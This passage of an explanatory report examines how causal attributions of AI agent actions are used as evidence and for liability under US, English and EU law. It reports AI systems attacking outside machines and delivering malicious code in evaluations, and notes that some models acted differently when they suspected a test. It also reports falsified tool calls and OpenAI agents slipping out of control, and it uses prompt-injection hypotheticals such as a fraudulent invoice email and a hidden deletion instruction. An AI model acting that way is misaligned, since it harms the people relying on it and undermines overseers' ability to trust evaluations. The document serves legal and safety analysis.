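| What counts as harmful | Trying to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target | Any severe act, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

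The two columns are not directly comparable because Anthropic counts more kinds of behavior and the AI that ran its scenario tried to provoke harmful acts. In both columns, Mythos 5 did much worse than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The problem also extends beyond Anthropic's models, since GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs.

Anthropic thinks better training explains at least part of the improvement, and a direct comparison supports this. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale, where 1 is the least biased reasoning and 10 the most, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released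 model's training, which it now calls a mistake.

AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked, it identified this purpose in 45% of answers. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment evaluation much more often.

Thinking that nothing is real can make a model more willing to attack, while thinking that its conduct is being tested can make it less willing. In Anthropic's scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Investigators who record both beliefs as "the model knew it was a test" would combine two opposite effects.

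Replays of the original incident avoid part of this problem because most of the context comes from a real run. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays from the point where it had committed to uploading the package, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But Opus 5 almost never held back in replays of the research model's run from the point where that model began attacking neighboring machines. These replays lasted only one turn and placed the newer models in the middle of another model's actions, so Anthropic does not consider them a reliable guide to how the newer models would behave from the start.

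Anthropic's training comparison is good evidence that the extra training reduced biased reasoning in its tests. To show that the training also made the models safer when they don't suspect a test, researchers would have to compare models at similar levels of suspicion, or change one model's suspicion while keeping everything else the same.

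## Presenting an attribution as evidence

Anthropic and AISI could choose how to present their findings, but a party who wants to use an attribution in court must satisfy rules written mostly for documents, witnesses and laboratory tests. Suppose the wholesaler in the invoice case sues the software company that supplied its agent. The wholesaler wants to submit the agent's log and call an expert who has re-run the agent with and without the fraudulent text. In a US federal court, it must show that the log is genuine, answer any hearsay objection to it, and persuade the judge that the expert's method is reliable.

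### Showing that the log is genuine

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. An engineer who knows the logging system can provide this by describing how it works and showing that it gives accurate results. Since 2017, a party can instead submit a signed certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generated, such as the agent's log. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, such as an image of the agent's disk, which the certifier usually checks by comparing its hash with that of the original.

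If the harness saved each request before sending it, the engineer can certify the log only as a record of what the harness sent. The model may have received something different, because the provider's server can clear old tool results before the model processes the request. Only the provider's records could establish what the model received.

A genuine log can also contain false entries. The US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) points out that a certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but not reliability. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could truthfully have certified an exact copy of every transcript, including the 96 or more with falsified tool calls. Rule 901(b)(9), on which the engineer relies, blurs this distinction because it mentions accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* studies how federal courts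 have used the rule since 2020 and discusses a warning from the committee's reporter that abolishing it could cause problems for simple machine records.

The committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) that would apply if one side claimed that the other had used AI to invent a transcript. The party making the claim would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve, partly because few courts have had to deal with such fakes.

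### Whether a model's words count as a statement

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so courts have generally held that a machine's output is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted a satellite image on which Google Earth had automatically placed a marker and coordinates. The court reasoned that the program had made the assertion, and that the marker would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labeled it.

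An agent's log mixes human and machine text, so whether something in it is hearsay depends on the entry and what a party wants to prove with it. The wholesaler can use the fraudster's email to show what the agent read, because nobody is asking the court to believe what the email says. The wholesaler can use the copied payment notes in the same way. A supplier's later email saying that it never sent an invoice is hearsay if the wholesaler uses it to prove that the supplier never sent one. The supplier would have to testify, or the wholesaler would need an exception to the hearsay rule. When an agent's message repeats a person's claim, the claim still has the same hearsay problem.

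It is less clear how the rules of evidence apply to an agent's chain of thought. The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The party opposing the evidence therefore has less protection. Under the present rules, an employee with no technical knowledge might testify that the agent admitted ignoring its instructions, although the confessions in the Replit and PocketOS cases show that such an admission may explain very little.

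Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wants to close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In his abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that the rules already handle people, "the most complex machines of all", this way. Courts would still admit some AI statements under the existing exceptions. Under this rule, the agent's later explanation of the payment would need an exception. The wholesaler could still use the original reasoning to show what text the model had in its context when it paid, since that use doesn't depend on the reasoning being true.

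Extending the definition might also have an unexpected effect, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements, or those of its agents and employees about their work, when an opponent offers them as evidence. If an AI agent's words counted as statements, opponents would probably argue that they were the company's own. No court appears to have decided whether software can be an "agent" for this purpose.

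### Reliability under Rule 702

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has a known error rate, whether standards control its use, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges don't have to use every factor, and weakness on one doesn't necessarily exclude the evidence.

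| Method | Testing | Known error rate | Standards | Peer review | General acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Yes. An examiner can recompute the hashes and compare entries with outside records. | Negligible for detecting a changed copy, but unknown for events the logging program missed. | Hashing has published standards. No common standard fixes what an agent's log must contain. | Extensive for hashing | Yes, for ordinary computer records |
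| Locating the decisive step | Partly. Researchers compare answers with human labels, which are mostly opinions about what would have happened. | High. The best systems named the exact step in under a third of long runs. | None. Benchmarks define the decisive step differently. | Some | No |
| The agent's own account | Partly. Hint tests show whether a model mentions a known influence, not whether its account of this act is true. | No single rate. Models acknowledged from 25% to about 90% of hints, depending on the model and test. | None for the questions or their wording | Some, much of it critical | No |
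| Ablation | Yes. Anyone with the context and the model can repeat a removal. | Low for some planted instructions, but largely unknown for ordinary causes. | None for what to remove or what to put in its place | Yes, for several methods | As a research tool |
| Attention | Yes. Researchers can check the scores against ablation. | It changes with the task, so a rate from documents may not hold for agents. | None for choosing heads and layers | Yes, but the reviewed papers disagree about what attention explains. | No |
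| Re-running | Yes. It is itself an experiment. | An expert can calculate the error due to chance, but not the error due to an unrealistic edit. | None for the edit, starting point or number of runs | Some, mainly for chains of thought | Repeated trials are standard science. Their use on agents is new. |

Re-running the agent has the best case for admission because the expert can show the judge a comparison group, a count and a margin of error. Asking a language model to identify the decisive step has the weakest case. An expert can still use the model's answer, or attention scores, to choose what to test, as long as the conclusion rests on the tests. An expert who presents attention scores as proof of cause would have to explain why they agree with ablation on runs like the one in dispute.

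A generally sound method can still fail in a particular case. If the expert tested a reconstructed context, or a newer version of the model, the other side can argue that the results apply to a different system. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

Rule 702 also applies to AI tools that an expert relies on. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts and found serious mistakes in its work. An expert who used a model this way in a lawsuit would have to show how often it was wrong on a sample that people had checked.

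No court appears to have ruled on whether ablation, attention scores or re-runs of an AI agent satisfy Rule 702.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so a party might try to avoid it by presenting a program's output without an expert witness. For example, the wholesaler could ask an office worker to run the log through an attribution tool and read out the result. The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such output if it would count as expert opinion had a person given it.

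The Advisory Committee revised the proposal in May 2026 after many commenters objected that the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. A party would have to give advance notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

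A draft note suggests that judges ask whether someone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it. It also says that if nobody can explain how the system reached a result, judges should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable, though validation studies with a low error rate could overcome this. Software that names a decisive step would have difficulty meeting that standard on long runs.

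An agent's explanation of its own act might fall under the rule too, because a human witness would need expertise to explain why software behaved as it did. The log entry for the payment probably would not, since it records an act and contains no opinion.

None of this is federal law yet. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comment on the first version closed in February 2026, and in June the committee that supervises all the federal rules sent the proposal back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the Advisory Committee scheduled an October symposium on whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were needed at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary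 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Utah, however, has its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which took effect on March 6, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

### England and Wales after Horizon

Courts in England and Wales start by presuming that a computer was working properly. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party in a criminal case to prove this before using a computer's records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section in 1997. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the present rule as a common-law presumption that holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. If someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party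 relying on it must prove that it worked. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, writes that the threshold for raising such a doubt is low in principle.

The Post Office cases show how hard it can be in practice. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, reported shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran them. A High Court judge found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. It also reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal of section 69 and, after the repeal, did not have to prove that Horizon worked.

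Lawyers and campaigners still disagree about how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. It could still have mattered, because defendants had to find evidence of a fault in a system whose records they did not control. A customer harmed by a company's AI agent could be in the same position.

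Reform has been slow. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption with a requirement that courts be reasonably satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported it, had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also described a letter in which the minister said that France requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, while Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output.

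The rules have changed little since then. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer". But the committee's amendments in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay. Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, wants prosecutors to bear the burden of proving that software is reliable and to treat the known errors of probabilistic systems as evidence that may help the defense.

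The presumption that a computer worked properly is also poorly suited to an AI agent. A server can run a language model exactly as its engineers intended while the model writes something false. The presumption may therefore support the log's dates and account numbers, but it gives no reason to believe the agent's explanation of the payment.

English law has separate rules for what the model wrote. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's statement depends on information from a person, a party in a criminal trial has to prove that the information was accurate. In civil cases, courts generally admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it. The criminal rules have no counterpart to Rule 702 for expert methods. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) confirm that the common law still governs admissibility, although practice directions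 list considerations that resemble the Daubert factors.

### What forensic science learned about error rates

Courts accepted bite marks, shoeprints and bullet comparisons for decades before anyone had properly measured how often examiners were wrong. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed these methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* and distinguished two requirements. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate. It has validity as applied if the examiner is capable of using it properly and did so in the case.

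PCAST wanted methods that rely on human judgment to be tested by having many examiners decide cases whose answers only the researchers know. Fingerprint comparison met this standard, though its error rates were higher than many jurors would expect. In an FBI study, examiners wrongly declared a match about once in 604 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people. PCAST recommended also telling jurors the upper end of the statistical range, which was one in 306. The Department of Justice rejected parts of the PCAST report, and courts have continued to admit some of the methods the report criticized, often with limits on how confidently examiners may state their conclusions.

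Attribution needs the same kind of test. Researchers could build runs, establish the cause of each by trying every relevant combination of components, and then give the records to investigators who don't know the answers. Some of the causes should be ordinary mistakes, since methods find planted instructions much more easily. The test also needs many cases, because an investigator who makes no errors in 60 has shown only that the true error rate is probably below about 5%.

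Existing benchmarks meet this standard only in part, because many of their labels record readers' opinions and not tested causes.

### Reporting a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists often report how much more probable a finding is under one side's account than under the other's:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | account A) / P(finding | account B)

Suppose the wholesaler's log recorded the payment but not the agent's context or reasoning. The wholesaler argues that the fraudulent wording was in the agent's context when it decided to pay. The software company argues that the server had already cleared that wording from the context. An expert re-runs the agent and finds the same payment rates as in the earlier example, 60% with the wording and 12% without it.

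likelihood ratio = 0.60 / 0.12 = 5

The agent is five times as likely to make the payment with the wording as without it. The expert should also report the 95% interval for this ratio, which is about 2.3 to 11 with 50 runs per account.

It would be a mistake to tell the court that the odds are five to one that the agent had the wording. Those odds also depend on the other evidence:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

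If the other evidence makes the two accounts equally likely, the odds become 5 to 1 in favor of the wholesaler's account, or a probability of 83%. If the server's settings make the wholesaler's account only a quarter as likely as the software company's, the odds become 5 to 4, or 56%. The expert can supply the ratio, but the judge or jury has to weigh the other evidence.

This likelihood ratio helps to establish whether the text was present. The probability of necessity, which was 0.80 in the earlier example, is the probability that the payment depended on the text, given that the text was present.

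Courts have been wary of likelihood ratios when nobody has measured the underlying rates. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal in England criticized an expert's use of them for shoeprints because it relied on overly uncertain data about how common the shoes were. Re-running an agent avoids much of this problem by producing the rates directly, provided the edited runs realistically represent each side's account.

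### How the choice of edit can decide the answer

A party can get a favorable result without falsifying anything. The first four rows below use the probabilities from the ablation example in the invoice case, and the last two use invented results for other edits.

| Edit | Probability of payment without a phone call | What a party could argue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Remove the email's message | 0.88 | The company that filters the wholesaler's mail: the email hardly mattered. |
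| Remove the payment notes | 0.87 | The colleague who wrote them: the notes hardly mattered. |
| Remove both | 0.05 | The software company: the fraudster's wording caused the payment. |
| Remove both, but keep the agent's conclusion that nobody needs to phone | 0.85 | The wholesaler: the model's own bad reasoning was to blame. |
| Keep both, and add a reminder of the phone rule just before payment | 0.03 | The wholesaler: the software company should have built in a reminder. |

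Every number could be correct, so the court has to decide which comparison matches the claim. If the wholesaler accuses the filtering company of letting the fraud through, the right comparison is with what would have happened if the filter had worked. The colleague's copy came through the same filter, so a working filter would have kept the wording out of both the email and the notes. The filtering company's edit removes only one of them, so it is the wrong comparison for this claim.

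In AISI's replays for the Mythos 5 investigations, clarifications about the target did not stop the attack, but an explicit prohibition usually did. A lawyer could show a jury only the first result and argue that nothing in the context would have stopped the model, or show only the second and make the attack look like the result of one missing sentence.

An expert can also find an effect where there isn't one by trying enough edits. If each harmless edit has a 5% chance of appearing to matter, and the expert tries 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one does is:

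1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If an expert tried several edits and reported only the successful one, the report would look the same as one from an expert who tried a single edit and found a real effect. Adding runs until the result looks favorable causes a similar problem. Nobody can detect either practice from the final percentages, so the other side needs the full list of what the expert tried.

### What an expert report should contain

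An expert should write down the hypotheses before running anything. In the invoice case, the expert might hypothesize that the fraudulent wording raised the payment rate, that either copy was enough, and that the agent would usually have paid anyway. The plan should define what counts as a payment and specify the starting point, the exact text of every edit, the number of runs, and the method of analysis. The expert can hash the plan and have an outside service timestamp the hash, so that others can verify that the plan came before the runs. If an early result suggests a new edit, the expert can still test it, but should label it as an addition and confirm the result with fresh runs.

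The report should then list every intervention, including failed ones, trial runs and edits that had no effect. Each entry should give the number of runs, the number of payments and the interval around the payment rate. If the expert excluded runs because a simulated tool broke down, the report should give the reason and show the result with them included. If an AI grader counted the payments, the expert should state its error rate on a sample that people checked without knowing which arm each run came from.

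An expert who attributes the harmful action to the email should also test alternative explanations. The expert should report what happened after harmless control edits, after removing the email and the notes together, and after swapping in a different model. The expert should also show how closely the restored agent matched the recorded one at ordinary steps. If any alternative remains untested, perhaps because the log has a gap, the expert should explain how that limits the conclusion.

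The other side must also be able to repeat the work. It needs the original and edited contexts as raw text, the model version and sampling settings, the tool simulator, the code, the graders' instructions and all the outputs. A confidential log or a closed model makes this harder, but a judge can restrict who sees the material, and the provider can run the other side's edits through its ordinary service. Both sides could also agree on a set of edits in advance and have one neutral expert run them.

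If the provider retires the model before the other side has run its own tests, that side's expert can still recount the payments and check the arithmetic, but can't try a different edit. A party that plans to rely on re-runs should ask the provider to keep that version available, and invite the other side to submit its own edits before the model is retired.

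## From a traced cause to legal responsibility

Suppose the court admits the wholesaler's re-runs and accepts that the fraudulent wording led the agent to pay. To hold the software company liable, the wholesaler still needs to show that the company broke a contract or was careless, and that the loss is one the company should answer for.

### Factual cause, foreseeability and intervening acts

Courts in the United States and England divide causation into factual cause and legal cause. Factual cause usually means but-for cause, with exceptions for harm that any one of several causes would have produced alone. When two separate fires merged and burned down a house, for example, many American courts treated both as causes, so neither responsible party could avoid liability by blaming the other. By the same reasoning, the email and the payment notes could both count as causes of the payment, even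 though removing either barely changes the payment rate.

Legal cause limits liability, mainly to the kinds of harm that a defendant could have foreseen. Foreseeability depends on what the defendant could have known beforehand, so re-running the agent after the loss can't establish it. The software company's earlier test results, complaints from other customers and published attacks on similar agents are better evidence.

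A third person's deliberate crime can break the legal link between a defendant's mistake and the harm, but usually not if the defendant had a duty to guard against that crime. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked and a thief stole from it. The court held the decorator liable for the theft, because the point of locking a door is to keep thieves out. A rule that staff must phone the supplier before paying into a new account similarly guards against fraud.

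The agent's decision also came between the software company's work and the loss. But an agent has no legal duties and no money, so a claim has to be brought against a person or a company.

| Party | Likely basis of responsibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Deliberate deception | Victims often can't find the fraudster or recover the money |
| Software company that supplied the agent | Its contract, and reasonable care in design, testing and warnings | The contract may limit what it owes |
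| Model developer | Reasonable care in training, testing and warnings | It may have no contract with the wholesaler |
| Wholesaler, as deployer | Reasonable care in setting permissions and supervising the agent | Its own carelessness can reduce its claim |
| Employee and colleague, as users | Reasonable care at work | Their employer usually answers for their mistakes |

The wholesaler lost only money, and US and English courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a business in its position often has to rely on its contract. Contracts can put the loss on the customer. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear losses from their own AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

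### Three findings in the invoice case

The table shows three invented versions of the case. In each, the fraudulent invoice with the new account number stays in the context, and only the listed edit changes how often the agent pays without having anyone phone the supplier.

| Finding | Edit | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted email | Remove the fraudulent wording from the email and the notes | 60% | 12% |
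| Ambiguous instruction | Change the employee's "clear everything today" to "pay what is due after the usual checks" | 60% | 10% |
| No outside trigger | Make both edits together | 60% | 58% |

If the planted wording mattered, the software company will blame the fraudster and the colleague who copied the email. The wholesaler can reply that fraudsters often send businesses fake notices of changed bank details, so anyone selling an agent that pays invoices should guard against them. The wholesaler can also use the 12% figure to show that the agent sometimes skips a mandatory call even without the deceptive wording.

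An ambiguous instruction weakens the wholesaler's case, because the wholesaler is responsible for its employee's wording. The software company can say that the agent reasonably took "clear everything today" as permission to skip the call. The wholesaler can reply that people often write hurried requests and that the agent should have asked before ignoring a standing rule. If a court accepts both arguments, it may reduce the wholesaler's compensation instead of rejecting the claim.

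If there was no outside trigger, the invoice still supplied the account number, but neither the deception nor the employee's wording explains why the agent didn't arrange the call. The dispute then shifts to the software company and the model developer. If a different model in the same software nearly always arranges the call, the original model is probably a source of the problem. If the original model stops paying once the payment tool requires proof of a call, the software company could have prevented the loss by building in that check. The wholesaler would have a weaker claim if it had seen the agent skip calls before and kept using it.

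### Whether a probability of 0.80 proves causation

In most civil cases in the United States and England, the claimant has to prove that a fact is more likely true than not. The re-runs gave a probability of necessity of 0.80, so the email seems to meet that standard as a cause. Courts have debated similar reasoning for decades in cases about drugs and toxic substances, where scientists often know how much more common an illness is among exposed people but not what made a particular person ill.

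The comparison uses the relative risk, which is the rate with exposure divided by the rate without it. For the email, it is 0.60 / 0.12 = 5. The probability of necessity equals 1 − 1 / relative risk, so it is above 50% whenever the relative risk is above 2. Lawyers therefore call this the "doubling of risk" test. A federal appeals court applied the test in 1995, after the Supreme Court had sent the *Daubert* case back to it. The claimants said Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, had caused their birth defects. The court required them to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk, and they lost.

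The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected that the formula can understate the probability of causation, as when the email sometimes prevents a payment. If the agent paid in 60% of runs with the email and 35% without it, the formula would give 42% and the wholesaler would fail the test. But 42% is a minimum, so failing the test doesn't prove that the email probably made no difference.

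Overdetermination causes a similar problem. If the email and the payment notes were each almost enough to cause the action alone, a court that applied the doubling test to each separately would find that neither caused it.

Some judges also object to deciding what happened to one person from statistics about a group. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman said a bus had forced her car off the road. Only one company was licensed to run buses on that street, but a Massachusetts court held that this was not enough to show the bus was the company's. Several justices of the UK Supreme Court were similarly cautious about statistical proof in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an asbestos case. The objection is weaker for re-runs, because they use the same model and context as the disputed run, while people in a medical study differ in health and history.

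A court may also doubt that the re-runs represent the original agent, perhaps because the provider has changed the model. If the judge is only 60% confident that they do, and has no other evidence of causation, the re-runs support a probability of causation of 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The wholesaler needs a probability above 0.50, which would require the judge to be more than 62.5% confident. Checks on how closely the restored agent matches the recorded one can therefore decide the case.

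The all-or-nothing result is harder to defend when the same agent serves many businesses. Suppose 1,000 businesses suffer equal losses, and the true probability that the agent's flaw caused the loss is 42% in each case. The software company would pay nothing, although the flaw had caused about 420 of the losses. At 80%, it would pay for all 1,000, including about 200 that the flaw did not cause. A court could instead award each business 42% or 80% of its loss, but courts have made such proportional awards only in limited kinds of cases.

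A relative risk well above 2 is good evidence for a claimant if the experiment is sound, but a lower one is a poor reason to reject a claim automatically. Even a 0.80 probability of causation may not be enough in some courts. German civil courts, for example, generally require the judge to be personally convinced, to the point that no reasonable doubt remains for practical purposes.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

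*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. It covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too.

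Under a May 2026 correction, the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Companies often update agents after selling them, so courts may have to decide when an update has changed an older agent enough to bring it under the new rules.

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons. This damage includes death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally, but not damage to property used only for work. The wholesaler's claim fails because the wholesaler is a company, and its lost money does not result from any of these kinds of damage.

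A different hypothetical case would qualify. A family buys a household assistant from an app company that built it on another company's model. An email with a hidden instruction makes the assistant delete the family's photo archive, and recovering the photos costs €6,000. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) also notes that consumers can claim for lost data under Germany's new rules.

The family still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Once it has shown that its claim is plausible, it can ask the court under Article 9 to order the app company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a log contains millions of tokens.

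Article 10 then allows the court to presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove:

| What the family establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
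| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The family may therefore win without identifying the text or reasoning step that led to the deletion. It could argue that an assistant that deletes photos because an incoming email told it to is obviously malfunctioning. The app company can rebut any presumption, for example by using re-runs to show that the assistant would have deleted the archive for a harmless reason. The company can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker, because Article 13 doesn't allow a reduction when a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage. But the court may reduce the family's compensation if the family was also at fault.

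Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave October 8 as the date of the German parliamentary vote. The Bundestag passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas reports that it takes effect on December 9. If another country misses the deadline, the family generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The family would have to rely on national law, which courts interpret in line with the directive where they can.

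Under the directive, businesses like the wholesaler have to rely on contracts and other national rules. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Logging and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Most of its duties on logs and incidents apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The deadline for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate is in August 2028.

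| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider of a high-risk system | Build the system so that it can record relevant events automatically |
| Retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs they control for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, 10 days for a death, or 2 days for the most disruptive cases |
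| Incident reporting for models (Article 55) | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Document serious incidents and report them without undue delay |

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The other three duties apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they follow the new deadlines. They probably would not cover the wholesaler's agent, because paying invoices is not a use listed in Annex III.

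After a serious incident, the provider has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would help preserve the original model for re-runs. The logs of relevant events required by Article 12 are less useful for causal work because they need not contain the exact context of every model call.

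Six months is also short compared with the three years a victim normally has to sue under the Product Liability Directive, which start when the victim knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company could comply with the AI Act, delete its logs after six months and face a claim a year later. The two laws do support each other in one respect, since the directive's preamble gives a lack of legally required logging equipment as an example of a safety violation that lets a court presume a defect.

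### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. Under existing law, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person was also careless, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify its effect on such defenses and evidence, according to a legislative floor analysis.

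If the wholesaler sued in California, the software company could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to skip the call. It could still use the re-runs to argue that the fraudster's wording or the employee's instruction caused the payment. If the re-runs showed no outside trigger, they would help the company much less, because the remaining explanation, that the agent skipped the call on its own, would be close to the forbidden defense.

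Courts will have to distinguish arguments about foreseeability from arguments that blame the AI for acting on its own, and the line may be hard to draw. A developer might show that the agent behaved in a way that no test had ever produced, and argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The law allows this as evidence about foreseeability, but it also comes close to blaming the AI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

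California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

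The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on AB 316. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money and profits, and court orders to stop the alleged practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but disclosed only 27 publicly.

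The state argues that OpenAI's decisions caused the attack, so it does not need to prove which message led a particular agent to join. The agents' records could still help the state show what OpenAI should have noticed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had been using message boards in training since May, and the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI could use the same records to argue that the agents' methods were too unusual to foresee.

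*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. OpenAI also points to its technical report, the independent inquiry and its stronger safeguards. This response could help OpenAI argue that it acted responsibly after the attack, but if the problem was widely known beforehand, the attack looks more foreseeable.

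Private groups have brought related suits. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes one in which a public interest nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued five AI companies in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Like the state's suit, both focus more on what the companies knew or did than on the causes within a single run.

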